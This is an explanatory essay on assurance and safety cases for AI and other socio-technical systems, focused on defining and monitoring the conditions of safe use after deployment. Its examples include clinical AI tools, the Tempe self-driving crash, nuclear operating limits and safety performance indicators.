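# Monitoring the Conditions of Safe Use in Assurance Cases for AI and Other Socio-Technical Systems

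## Assurance cases and why they need checking after deployment

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated setting. A safety case is an assurance case in which that property is safety. The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) connects this history to a change in regulation, from prescribing each safeguard to setting a goal and requiring the company that builds or runs the system to show how it meets that goal.

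The company does most of this before the system goes into use. Its argument then has to hold for years, which it does only under certain conditions: the surroundings are as assumed, the technology performs as it did in testing, people use it as expected, and the responsible organisations carry out their duties. Somebody has to keep checking these conditions, and a well-made case also serves as a list of them.

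### A small example

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it partly with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden change of dose can send blood pressure dangerously high or low or upset the heart's rhythm. Habli and colleagues describe a program that learned to recommend doses by reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trying actions and scoring the results. The researchers counted how often consecutive doses differed by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Doctors made changes that large 3% of the time, while the program recommended them 35% of the time for the same patients. After the researchers added a penalty for large changes and retrained the program, its rate fell to 8%.

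Suppose a hospital wants to use the retrained program. Its safety case might start from the claim that the program is acceptably safe for treating sepsis in this intensive care unit. A claim is a statement that can be true or false and that the argument depends on. The argument might then address each hazard in turn. For sudden dose changes, one supporting claim would be that the program rarely recommends them, with the 8% figure as evidence. That probably isn't enough, since 8% is still more than twice the doctors' own rate. The hospital would also want to claim that a doctor looks at every recommendation and overrides the bad ones, and would need separate evidence for this, perhaps from a simulated ward. The whole argument is made for a specific context, which here is this ward, this drug and this version of the program. It also rests on assumptions, which it takes as true without proving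 them. For example, it might assume that next year's patients will resemble those in the test records and that a doctor on the night shift has time to look at the recommendations.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a common way of drawing such a case. Rectangles hold claims, which GSN users call goals. Parallelograms hold strategies, the reasoning that breaks a claim into smaller ones (here, hazard by hazard). Circles hold evidence, rounded boxes hold context, and ovals marked with an A hold assumptions. Arrows with solid heads run from each claim down to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads point to context and assumptions. An empty diamond under a claim means that nobody has supported it yet. A reviewer can start at the oval about night-shift doctors, follow the arrows back up, and see which claims lose their support if the assumption is false.

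### Why approval is partly a prediction

When the hospital approves this case, it is partly making a forecast, because the 8% came from past patients and the claim is about future ones. In the slides *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, Habli borrows a list of what a safety argument typically depends on: the design, the configuration and environment, a list of hazards, a claim that the list is sufficient, an estimate of each risk, claims that the chosen safeguards work, and a claim that any safeguards left out were not reasonably practicable. All of these can change, and they often do.

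Some assumptions in an assurance case are already wrong when the system is deployed. Habli and colleagues cite a study of how intensive care staff give intravenous drugs. The written procedure requires a prescription before the nurse starts the infusion. In an emergency, or when the doctor is too busy to write one, the nurse may start on the doctor's verbal instruction and receive the prescription later. Software that refused to proceed without an electronic prescription would follow the written procedure but obstruct staff in these situations. An assurance case that assumed staff always follow the written procedure would therefore be wrong from launch.

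People who write cases are prone to miss this sort of thing. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) discusses two criticisms by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Authors who start by presuming a system is safe tend to gather evidence that agrees with them, and they often write the case only after development is complete. The official inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan had already warned of a culture of "paper safety".

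Other assumptions are true at launch but become false later. The hospital may open a new unit that changes the mix of patients, or the supplier may update the model. Doctors who checked every recommendation in the first month may check fewer by the twelfth because the program has so often been right. Safety researchers call this kind of gradual loosening practical drift. For systems built on machine learning, *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes shifts in the incoming data, evolving requirements, and new technology around the system. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy expect autonomous systems to change more in operation than other systems do, both in their software and in their surroundings.

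A stricter review before launch might have caught the prescription problem, but no review could have caught a change that had not happened yet. When a hospital finds a false assumption, it also needs to know when the assumption became false so that it can decide which records to recheck. If the assumption was false from the start, every patient since launch was exposed and the hospital should recheck all records since then, but if it became false in March, the hospital can start with the records from March.

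*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the traditional assurance case as static: it establishes enough confidence to approve a system for service, and nobody should have to update it often. On that view, having to revise the argument after the system enters service shows that it was invalid from the start. This is fair for the prescription example, but not for an argument that was sound for the ward as it stood on the day of approval. It also gives the people who own the case a reason not to reopen it, since doing so looks like admitting that they got it wrong.

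### From a fixed case to a maintained one

Safety standards have long required owners to revise a safety case when the system changes. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, found that the standards offered little advice on how to do it. Requirements, argument, evidence and design information depend on one another, so one change can force many more. They called this a "ripple effect" and found it hard to trace through badly structured documents. Tracing it helps once somebody knows that something has changed, but it doesn't help them detect the change.

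Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) addressed that problem in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, using an example from aviation. They call a safety case dynamic when its owners keep it connected to the running system. Habli's slides on the paper list four attributes of the approach. Continuity means treating safety as an operational matter. Proactivity means watching for the precursors of hazardous behaviour as well as for faults and failures. Computability means calculating current confidence from operating data, probably with much automation. Updatability means keeping the argument well formed but unfinished, with open tasks, because the system is still evolving.

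The work runs in a loop of four activities: identify, monitor, analyse and respond.

- **Identify.** The safety team looks for places where the case is uncertain, which Habli calls assurance deficits, and ties each to a variable in the system or its environment. In the sepsis example, doubt about whether doctors check the recommendations might become the share of recommendations they open and how long they spend on each.
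- **Monitor.** The team gathers data on those variables from operating records, maintenance, incident reports and the organisation's own safety management.
- **Analyse.** It compares the data with thresholds and revises its confidence in the claims concerned. Claims support one another, so a loss of confidence low in the argument has to carry upwards.
- **Respond.** It changes the system, the environment or the case. How it does so depends on the effect of the new data on confidence, on the options it has planned in advance, and on how urgent the matter is.

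Habli gives two example rules for the last step. If traffic density rises past the limit the argument assumed, software deletes the branch of the argument that depends on that limit. If confidence in a claim drops below a set value, the software creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence behind it. Deleting a branch can improve safety only indirectly, by showing that the top claim has lost part of its support, which is a reason to restrict or stop the system.

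Little of this exists in practice. The slides leave hard questions open, such as how to pick the most important deficits from a large number. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) criticizes the founding work for not explaining how to define the monitors, collect the data, link a violation to the case, or respond to it. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, have since worked on the link by connecting safety performance measurements to the case's underlying risk model, and other researchers attach safety performance indicators (metrics with thresholds) to single claims. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) warns that calculated confidence can mislead when there is little evidence from operation. Applications were still scarce at the end of 2025, according to *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a paper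 on robots that work alongside people. The idea has caught on, though, and Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases*, describes modern cases as models that people increasingly use to make decisions during operation as well as design.

The BIG argument, from the University of York, widens what an assurance case has to cover. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness. An integrated one links social, ethical and technical claims so that a reader can trace one to another. A grounded one follows established safety practice, which starts from hazards and the setting in which the system is used.

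The York scheme arranges separate arguments in layers. The ethical argument at the top has to show that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone affected. The argument below it is that the whole system stays sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, both inside and outside its defined operating context. The bottom layer contains arguments about the AI models, with one template for models trained for a single purpose and another for general-purpose models.

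The sepsis program shows why the parts of an assurance case are linked. The researchers turned a clinical hazard, the sudden dose change, into a penalty in the software's training. If doctors later decided that a smaller change was also dangerous, anyone following the links would see that the training and the test results were out of date. The ethical and safety arguments are linked in a similar way, because doctors who don't feel free to disagree with the program oversee it poorly, whatever the procedure requires.

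Habli and colleagues write that a safety case for something as complex as AI is "rarely static", and they want monitoring and updates built into the process. However, they provide a template with parts for others to fill in, and they call for case studies of real AI systems. They also acknowledge that there is no robust evidence that regulating through safety cases works, and that industries have adopted them largely because they look sensible. Data from operation won't settle whether this kind of regulation works, but they can at least show whether a given argument matches the system it describes.

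### People and organisations as part of the system

A socio-technical system is a technology together with the people, procedures and organisations that make it work. The sepsis program is part of one in which the software recommends, a doctor decides, the hospital sets staffing and training, and a regulator decides what evidence to accept. McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021) divide such systems into three layers in *Safer Complex Systems*, a framework written for Engineering X, a programme of the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation. The governance layer consists of the laws, standards and softer incentives through which society expresses how much risk it will accept. The management layer coordinates design, operation and maintenance, often across several companies. The task and technical layer includes the technology and the work of the people who use it, some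 of whom never agreed to take part.

The framework covers systemic failures, which arise from the system as a whole and can happen without any part breaking first. It traces a path from the causes of complexity, such as rapid technological change, through its consequences, such as regulations that lag behind, to failure. Controls at design time and during operation can interrupt this path, and "exacerbating factors" make it harder to interrupt. McDermid and colleagues give more weight to controls during operation than traditional safety engineering does, because some behaviour of a complex system emerges only in use.

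*Safety, complexity and automated driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) applies the framework to a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software classified the pedestrian at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it restarted its prediction of the pedestrian's path with each change. It identified an unavoidable collision 1.2 seconds before impact. The designers had made it suppress braking in that situation to avoid braking for false alarms, and they assumed that an attentive operator would take over. The operator was looking at a phone. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to keep it from interfering with the functions under test.

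Accident investigators named the operator's inattention as the most probable cause. Burton and colleagues considered this alongside problems in the other layers. Uber's managers had assessed the risks poorly and had no adequate means of dealing with complacency among operators, and Arizona's transport department oversaw the testing ineffectively. An argument for the safety of those tests would have depended heavily on the operator being attentive, but nobody with the power to stop the tests was checking this effectively. This analysis calls for some caution, because an analyst who looks for governance failures after an accident will usually find some. McDermid and colleagues themselves call the framework preliminary and say that it is not a validated method. The crash is still adequate evidence for the narrower point that the last safeguard was a person whose attention depended on conditions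 set elsewhere.

For monitoring, it helps to use four slightly different layers. *Operating conditions* are the surroundings that the case assumes, such as the patients, the weather or the road. *Technical performance* is how the technology behaves. *Operator practice* is what the people who work with it do. *Governance* is whether the responsible organisations do their part, including the developer that makes the system, the deployer that puts it to use, and the regulator. This division splits McDermid and colleagues' task and technical layer into technical performance and operator practice, because a log of a program running normally is little evidence that anyone reads its output. It also combines their management and governance layers. Operating conditions have their own layer because they can change while everyone inside the system carries on as before.

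### What NIST found about monitoring AI

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The survey draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts took part in the workshops, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted workshop remarks and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring and a long list of difficulties. The survey focuses on generative AI and is not organised around assurance cases.

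Many of the difficulties apply to all monitoring. Participants reported a lack of trusted standards and tools, little sharing of information about incidents, software that changes faster than anyone can set up checks, weak incentives, and high cost. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and another said it was unclear what the plan was once somebody detected an anomaly. An assurance case partly addresses both problems, because it lists the statements that must stay true, and its owners can agree in advance what to do if one stops being true.

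Rao and colleagues also suggest that monitoring of human factors is relatively underexplored, because human factors produced a wider range of difficulties than any other category and took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature. Practitioners seem to worry about how people use these systems more than researchers write about it. This evidence is only suggestive. The reviewers found papers by searching, following citations and asking participants, so they could have missed research on human factors that was framed differently, as they acknowledge. The specific gaps are still convincing. Participants said they knew too little about who was using a system, what those people intended, and how their behaviour changed with use.

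The six categories go only partly into the four layers.

| NIST category | What it measures | Nearest layer | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Technical performance | Includes shifts in incoming data, which often begin in the surroundings |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Technical performance | Concerns servers and logs, not operating conditions, despite the name |
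| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Operator practice | Also takes in the quality and transparency of outputs; many users are members of the public, not trained operators |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Technical performance | Attackers belong to the surroundings, and control of access belongs partly to governance |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines | Governance | Narrower than governance, which also covers staffing, supervision and response to warnings |
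| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people and society | None | Mostly effects of the system, not conditions that its safety argument relies on |

Rao and colleagues note that their categories overlap, so some mismatches are to be expected, but two matter more than the rest. The first is that no category is devoted to operating conditions. A deployer who worked down the NIST list might notice that the sepsis program had become less accurate without having watched for the change in patients that caused it. The second concerns governance. Rao and colleagues treat an organisation's culture and incentives mainly as obstacles to monitoring, whereas in a safety case they are often among the things that need monitoring. The Tempe tests depended on Uber supervising its operators, and checking whether the vehicle complied with the rules would not have shown that the supervision was poor.

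## What a condition of safe use is

A condition of safe use is something that must stay true during operation for the safety argument to hold. In the Tempe tests, adequate supervision of the operators was one such condition. A statement is a condition of safe use if a claim in the safety case would lose support when that statement became false and everything else stayed the same.

A case can depend on a condition it doesn't state. A hospital that relies on doctors to check the sepsis program's recommendations also relies on them having a working screen, even if its case doesn't mention one. According to *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)*, a guide for assessors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a nuclear plant's legal duties cover operating limits that are only implicit in its safety case, as well as those formally labelled.

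Meeting every condition doesn't prove that a system is safe, because the argument may have missed a hazard.

### How it differs from similar terms

A *safety requirement* specifies what the system must do. The sepsis program's developers could require it to recommend sudden dose changes only rarely, and test this before release. The program could meet every requirement even on a ward where nobody reads its output. A condition of safe use can also concern the program itself, but it is then about continuing behaviour. Here, the program must keep recommending sudden changes about as rarely for this ward's patients as it did in the test.

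An *assumption*, which a case accepts without proof, may go unchecked for as long as the system runs. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) gives the example of the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, whose risk estimate assumed one event in 10 million flight hours, when two occurred in the first 52,000. Many assumptions are also conditions of safe use, but not all. "The test records were labelled correctly" is an assumption but not a condition, because it is about the past and can't become false during operation. "Doctors check the recommendations" is a condition even if the hospital had good evidence for it at launch and never had to assume it.

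Leveson wants organisations to monitor the assumptions behind a safety argument, including those that were wrong from the start. Since there are too many to monitor them all, Leveson would first ask whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without calculating how likely that is. By this test, an airline needs to consider that its staff may start taking shortcuts, but it can ignore meteorites.

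*Intended use* is the developer's statement of what a product is for and how people should use it. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that looks for cancer in images of prostate tissue. The US regulator approved it for "second read", in which a pathologist (a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue) makes a judgement and then checks it against the program's result. Its UK and European approvals also allow the pathologist to consult the program while making the judgement. Second reading is a safeguard only if pathologists commit to a diagnosis before they look at the program's result. A hospital could buy the program for its intended use and still fail to meet this condition if busy pathologists look at the result first.

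A condition describes a state that somebody can verify, whereas an instruction tells somebody what to do. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide*, reissued in August 2026, illustrates this with a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium. The maximum number of cans allowed inside it is an operating rule, which is ONR's term for a limit or condition that the safety case identifies as necessary. The procedure for moving cans in and out is an instruction. Workers could follow the procedure and still exceed the limit if somebody had miscounted the cans already there.

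The *operational design domain* is the set of circumstances for which developers design a system and argue that it is safe. It usually covers only the surroundings, such as the type of road and the weather. *AssuranceOps*, an article from DNV, which sells assurance services, lists things that can go wrong for a ship that uses AI to spot obstacles. Of these, fog and unfamiliar ports would normally fall under the operational design domain. A camera that wears out and a crew that comes to rely too much on the AI probably wouldn't, although both affect whether the safety argument holds.

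### Limits on nuclear plants

Nuclear plants already operate under conditions of this kind, which US regulators call limiting conditions for operation. *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines them as the lowest levels of equipment function or performance that safe operation requires. If a reactor fails to meet one, the company must shut it down or take a remedial action that its licence permits until the reactor meets the condition again. The regulation also requires surveillance, meaning tests, calibrations and inspections to confirm that the plant is within its limits.

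These limits come from the safety analysis. Among other things, the regulation requires a limiting condition for any process variable used as a starting point in certain accident analyses. In an example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the analysis assumes that pressure in the reactor's cooling system never exceeds 1,325 pounds per square inch. That figure becomes a limit in the plant's technical specifications, which the NRC attaches to the operating licence, so the company must monitor the pressure and keep it within the limit.

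The required actions come with deadlines. In its standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors, the NRC defines "actions" as steps that staff must take under stated conditions within stated completion times. ONR gives the example of a plant that normally needs four emergency feed pumps. The specifications might let it run on three for perhaps 24 hours during planned maintenance, possibly at reduced power or with extra checks on other systems. They might allow two pumps for a shorter time, after which staff would have to begin a controlled shutdown. The deadlines are a compromise, because shutting down a reactor also carries some risk.

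A usable condition therefore needs five things. It needs something observable, a limit, an owner, a checking interval and a consequence.

Staff should be able to measure and understand what they observe. A reactor's safety analysis may depend on the heat flowing through the surface of the fuel's metal casing, which operators can't read directly from an instrument. ONR therefore wants limits written, where possible, as pressures and temperatures that operators can measure.

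The limit should leave a margin before harm occurs. ONR imagines a glovebox that analysts can show is safe with four plutonium canisters but not with five. If the work never needs more than one canister at once, the rule for normal operation should allow only one. Further safeguards should prevent more than two, and four is the outer safety limit. A second canister therefore breaks the rule while the glovebox is still safe. ONR also wants margins for measurement error, since a faulty gauge can make a plant look compliant when it has already crossed the limit.

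The owner is the person who must make sure the check happens and somebody acts on the result. For the most important nuclear limits, ONR expects the company to appoint people with formal authorisation. The checking interval depends on how fast things can change. Staff might record temperatures every hour but confirm only at each shift handover that equipment is available.

A check may change nothing if no action depends on its result. Leveson recalls that engineers tested the O-rings that sealed the space shuttle's booster rockets and found that they could not be treated as independent safeguards. This was many years before the Challenger disaster of 1986, but nobody recorded the change in the database used for the launch decision. Limits can also fail when everybody knows them. Staff at the Bhopal chemical plant, for example, ignored the manual's limit on how full the tanks could be.

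An important limitation of the nuclear model for other industries is that its limiting conditions mostly concern equipment that staff can inspect or test. Nobody can test a doctor's attention the way staff can test whether a pump starts. US specifications deal with staff qualifications and organisation separately, under administrative controls.

### A safety case for one hospital

The prostate program is part of Paige Prostate Suite, which already had its UK approvals when three NHS trusts tried it in a study called ARTICULATE PRO. Jia and colleagues, two of whom worked for Paige, looked at what could go wrong once a particular hospital began using the product with its own computers and staff.

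They began by mapping the clinical workflow. The laboratory stains and scans the tissue, and the software analyses the images. A pathologist then reviews them and can click an "AI button" to see the software's result. If the software finds signs of cancer, it marks the most suspicious spot, shades a map of all the suspicious tissue, and grades how aggressive the cancer looks. The pathologist makes the final diagnosis.

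For each step, the team then asked what would happen if the output were missing, unwanted, early, late or incorrect. A missing output meant the software failed to flag a cancer, and an unwanted one meant a false alarm. "Early" had no practical meaning here. Incorrect outputs produced five hazards, including a marked spot on healthy tissue and a grade that the pathologist disagreed with. The team identified eight hazards in total, rated each for probability and severity, and judged all eight risks acceptable with the existing controls.

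They also asked the same questions about the data passing between computer systems, and this showed most clearly why approving a product doesn't assure a deployment. The hospital didn't want Paige's software to have access to patients' identities, so it removed the identifying details from each image before sending it and matched the result to the patient afterwards. This created a new way for one patient's result to appear against another patient's slides. As a safeguard, the hospital's IT specialists added a unique link for each patient inside the laboratory's own record system. A regulator examining Paige's product could not have assessed the new step or the safeguard, because both belonged to the hospital. The other two trusts connected the same software in different ways.

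The paper's broader claim to have found new hazards is weaker, because four of the eight are more detailed versions of a general hazard the developer had already listed, which covered errors in measuring or grading cancer. The extra detail is still useful to a hospital deciding what to monitor.

Several of the risk ratings depend on conditions of safe use. The team rated a delayed result as negligible because pathologists can work without the software, but that is true only while the hospital has enough pathologists. It also rated a badly placed spot as negligible because pathologists in this deployment rarely relied on the spot alone. In an earlier study, before Paige added the shaded map, one pathologist changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign after seeing the spot on healthy tissue. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the rating would have to change if pathologists stopped searching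 the rest of the slide. For seven of the eight hazards, the listed controls include an instruction that the pathologist should make the final decision. The case does not yet include evidence that pathologists do this independently.

The safety case is partial. Its top claim is that sufficient controls are in place for the risks of deploying the software in the hospital. Jia and colleagues divide this claim by hazard and then by control, but they mark all five of the lowest claims as undeveloped and leave the evidence to the wider study and the local safety teams. They also leave monitoring to future work. They suggest regular audits and tracking changes in the incoming data, errors of each kind, and the reasons pathologists disagree with the software. They don't set limits, owners or deadlines, so these suggestions are not yet usable conditions.

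The study's results came out in July 2026. According to the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026), pathologists used the software on biopsies from more than 1,000 men. The software flagged suspicious areas that were hard to spot, and in a small number of cases doctors offered different treatment options as a result. Pathologists also ordered fewer extra stains, which the university presents as a possible saving for overstretched laboratories. But the safety case lists those stains as a control against missed cancers and false alarms. The reduction may be harmless if the software mainly prevented unnecessary orders. A hospital relying on this safety case should find out which patients no longer get the extra stain, and it might set a condition that pathologists order one whenever they are unsure or disagree with the software.

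### Four conditions for an imaginary tool

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that reads chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer. The tool misses 5% of the X-rays that show cancer. A clinician also reads every X-ray and catches 80% of the cancers that the tool misses. Assume for simplicity that clinicians never dismiss a correct warning. Out of 1,000 X-rays that show cancer, the tool misses 50 and clinicians catch 40 of those, so 10 patients go home undiagnosed. The hospital claims in its safety case that the tool and clinicians together will miss no more than 2% of the X-rays that show cancer, or 20 in 1,000.

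This leaves some room for performance to worsen. The total would reach 2% if the tool's miss rate doubled to 10% and clinicians still caught 80% of the misses, or if the miss rate stayed at 5% and clinicians caught only 60%. But a hospital that set its limits at 10% and 60% could meet both and still miss 4% of cases (10% × 40%). Limits of 8% and 75% avoid this, because the total is 2% even if both figures reach their limits (8% × 25%).

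The hospital might write one condition for each layer as follows. The deadlines are only illustrative.

| Layer | Condition and limit | What the hospital observes | Owner | Interval | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Every X-ray the tool reads comes from a model of machine that the hospital tested with it | The machine model recorded in the image file | Imaging manager | Every image | The software withholds the tool's result, and a clinician reads the X-ray unaided that day |
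| Technical performance | The tool misses at most 8% of positive cases | The tool's stored results for patients with confirmed cancer | Clinical safety lead | Monthly, using the latest 300 confirmed cases | Within two days, a second clinician starts reading every X-ray that the tool calls clear |
| Operator practice | Clinicians catch at least 75% of the positive cases that the tool misses | Clinicians' original reports on the same patients | Head of radiology | Monthly, using the same cases | Within two days, the hospital hides the tool's results until clinicians have recorded their own reading |
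| Governance | Whenever one of the other conditions fails, staff complete the required action on time | The dates of failed checks and completed actions | Medical director | Monthly | The hospital suspends the tool until staff complete the overdue actions |

The medical director owns the governance condition because the people responsible for the other three shouldn't be the only judges of whether they acted on time. The list is far from complete and doesn't cover, for example, false alarms or changes in the mix of patients.

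### Hard cases

Some conditions can't be observed, at least not in time. The hospital doesn't know about the 10 patients whom both the tool and the clinician missed until they fall ill or somebody rechecks their X-rays. If it counts only the cancers it has found, it sees 990 cases, 40 of which the tool missed. It would conclude that the tool misses 4% and that clinicians catch every miss. Even with complete records, the numbers are small. Among 300 confirmed cases, the tool would miss about 15, and one more clinician error would lower the clinicians' catch rate from 80% to 73%, below the limit.

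The catch rate is still a condition of safe use, because the argument depends on it, but the hospital can't yet use it for timely monitoring. ONR allows a plant to measure a substitute if the safety case justifies the choice and defines an unambiguous relationship to the quantity that matters. The hospital could measure how often clinicians record their own reading before they open the tool's result. Paige's AI button allows something like this by hiding the result until the pathologist clicks. But a clinician can record "clear" after a two-second glance, so the link between this measure and the catch rate is much looser than a physical law. The hospital would have to test the link periodically by having other clinicians reread a sample of X-rays. If it can't find a good enough substitute, it should change the argument so that less depends on the condition, perhaps by having two clinicians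 read each X-ray.

In other cases the hospital meets a condition only because staff work around a fault. Suppose the safety case requires every result to reach the right patient's record and relies on the software link to ensure this. The link sometimes fails, but radiographers have learned to compare the names by hand and correct the mistakes, so an audit of the records finds no errors. The hospital meets the condition, but not for the reason given in the safety case. Its safety now depends on an undocumented habit that may lapse when the radiographers are busy or leave.

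For this reason, a condition should cover the safeguard as well as the result. The hospital should also count how often the link fails before anyone corrects it. It can then repair the link or make the manual check an official safeguard, with an owner and enough staff time. Simply telling radiographers to follow the written procedure would remove the only safeguard that works. To find such cases, the hospital can ask whether it would still meet the condition if everybody did exactly what the procedure requires.

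The developer also states some conditions that only the deployer can check. Paige's instructions limit the software to images of a certain type and quality and leave the final decision to the pathologist. The hospital can see its images and its pathologists at work, while the developer usually can't. The deployer therefore has to be responsible for the check, but the developer has to write a condition that can be checked. "For use by suitably trained clinicians" is too vague, because it doesn't define suitable training or identify a record that would show it. Railway suppliers pass similar lists of conditions to the companies that use their equipment, and long or ambiguous lists have caused difficulties.

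Deployers also have to send information back to the developer. If the developer's safety argument relies on clinicians catching most of the tool's misses, a low catch rate at one hospital is a reason to look at other hospitals. The purchase contract should state what each side will record and how soon it will report a failed check. A deployer that can't get the data it needs for a check should treat the condition as unsupported, even if the developer's manual states it clearly.

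## Working out what to monitor from the safety argument

The four conditions for the chest X-ray tool came from an argument of a few lines. A real safety case contains far more claims than its owners can monitor, and the system may also depend on things that nobody wrote down. Two methods address this problem. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, work through the written argument and look for events that would prove parts of it wrong. Leveson examines the people and organisations that control the system and looks for what each of them assumes. Both methods produce indicators, so it helps to define those first.

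### Indicators and UL 4600

A safety performance indicator is a metric with a threshold and a period of exposure, which engineers attach to a claim in the case. In Denney and Pai's example of aircraft that steer themselves while taxiing, the metric is the number of times an aircraft runs off the side of the runway. The threshold is one and the exposure is a million taxi operations, so a second overrun within the million would violate the indicator.

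They also set indicators for particular settings. If 10% of taxiing happens at dusk on a wet runway in poor visibility, the indicator for that setting allows one overrun in 100,000 operations. The airline would still need the overall indicator, because ten settings that each used up this allowance would together produce ten overruns per million operations.

UL 4600 brought indicators to self-driving vehicles. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL says the standard prescribes the topics that a safety case must address, and one chapter is entirely about metrics and indicators. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, proposed the definition that the standard now uses. An indicator compares a measured value with a threshold to determine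 whether a claim in the safety case holds.

By this definition, many statistics that companies collect are not indicators. How smoothly a car takes corners matters for comfort but may have nothing to do with crashes. A camera's rate of missed objects matters for safety, but engineers can't judge whether a rate of 1% is acceptable until they know how well the other sensors compensate. Some indicators are also meaningful only across a whole fleet. If the safety case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be within that rate or the start of a trend, and engineers need the fleet's history to tell which.

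Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, explain that evidence supports a claim and usually dates from before the assessment, while indicators detect situations in which the claim might be false. An indicator that stays within its threshold doesn't prove the claim, because a claim can be false even when its indicator isn't violated, as Ratiu and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. Herd and Heinemann add that in a case without numerical confidence, an indicator can only refute a claim or leave it unchanged.

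Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have occurred, such as crashes, and usually belong to claims near the top of the case. Leading indicators warn before harm occurs and belong to claims lower down, such as a claim about how often a sensor fails. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 doesn't accept lagging indicators alone. It also highly recommends comparing predictions from the leading indicators with later results from the lagging ones.

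The boundary between leading and lagging indicators isn't sharp. Wagner and Carlan count near misses and traffic violations as lagging. Koopman (2020), in *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics*, says they have some leading characteristics, because a car with many near misses will probably crash eventually. Both views make sense, because a near miss is a lagging indicator for the claim that the car keeps a safe distance and a leading indicator for the claim that it doesn't hit people.

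Koopman also shows why crash counts aren't enough. A car might have two computers, either of which can keep it running. The safety case assumes each computer fails once a year, but one of them actually fails every 10 minutes. Passengers notice nothing because the other computer takes over each time. The chance that both will fail together is far higher than the safety case assumes, but a count of crashes won't show this until one happens.

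### From a claim to a trigger

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy start with the finished safety case. For each element of the argument, engineers ask what could foreseeably happen in operation to defeat it, so that it no longer supports the claims above it. They write each answer as a challenge claim, which is hypothetical at this stage and would become true if certain observations (the counter-evidence) turned up. The resulting "operational dialectic argument" sets out the possible case against the system alongside the case for it.

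For each piece of counter-evidence, the engineers then decide what to monitor, what criterion to judge it by, and what value or event will be the trigger. An observation that reaches the trigger counts as counter-evidence, and somebody must respond to it.

The main claim in their example is that the software that detects objects for a self-driving car meets a particular safety requirement. One branch of the argument is that the software passed its tests, that the tests covered the conditions in which the car will drive, and that the test vehicle was sufficiently like the real one. Another branch is based on how the developers built the software, including a design review that found no errors that could contribute to hazards.

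The engineers can challenge the main claim directly if the software performs worse on the road than the requirement allows. They can challenge the claim about test coverage if the car encounters conditions that the developers didn't predict. They can challenge the claim about the test vehicle if somebody fits a new sensor or processor after launch, because the tests may then be poor evidence of how the car in use performs. Reports of changes to the vehicle would be the counter-evidence. The full example has nine monitors, which also draw on related parts of the case. Lidar, in the last row, is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

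| What engineers monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | The rate exceeds the rate in testing by 10% |
| Camera images | Light levels, surfaces, colours and similar features | Images fall outside the range of the test images |
| Physical changes to the vehicle | Changes that may affect the software's performance | Notice of a change |
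| Software errors found in operation | Errors in object detection | Notice of an error |
| Incident reports from the vehicle's operators | Incidents that involve object detection | Notice of an incident that may be hazardous |
| Camera calibration | Time since the last calibration | More than six months |
| Camera drift | Rate of drift | The rate exceeds the design assumption |
| Software version | Changes to the object detection software | The car is running an unapproved version |
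| Lidar health | Whether the lidar is available | The lidar sends no output to the object detection software |

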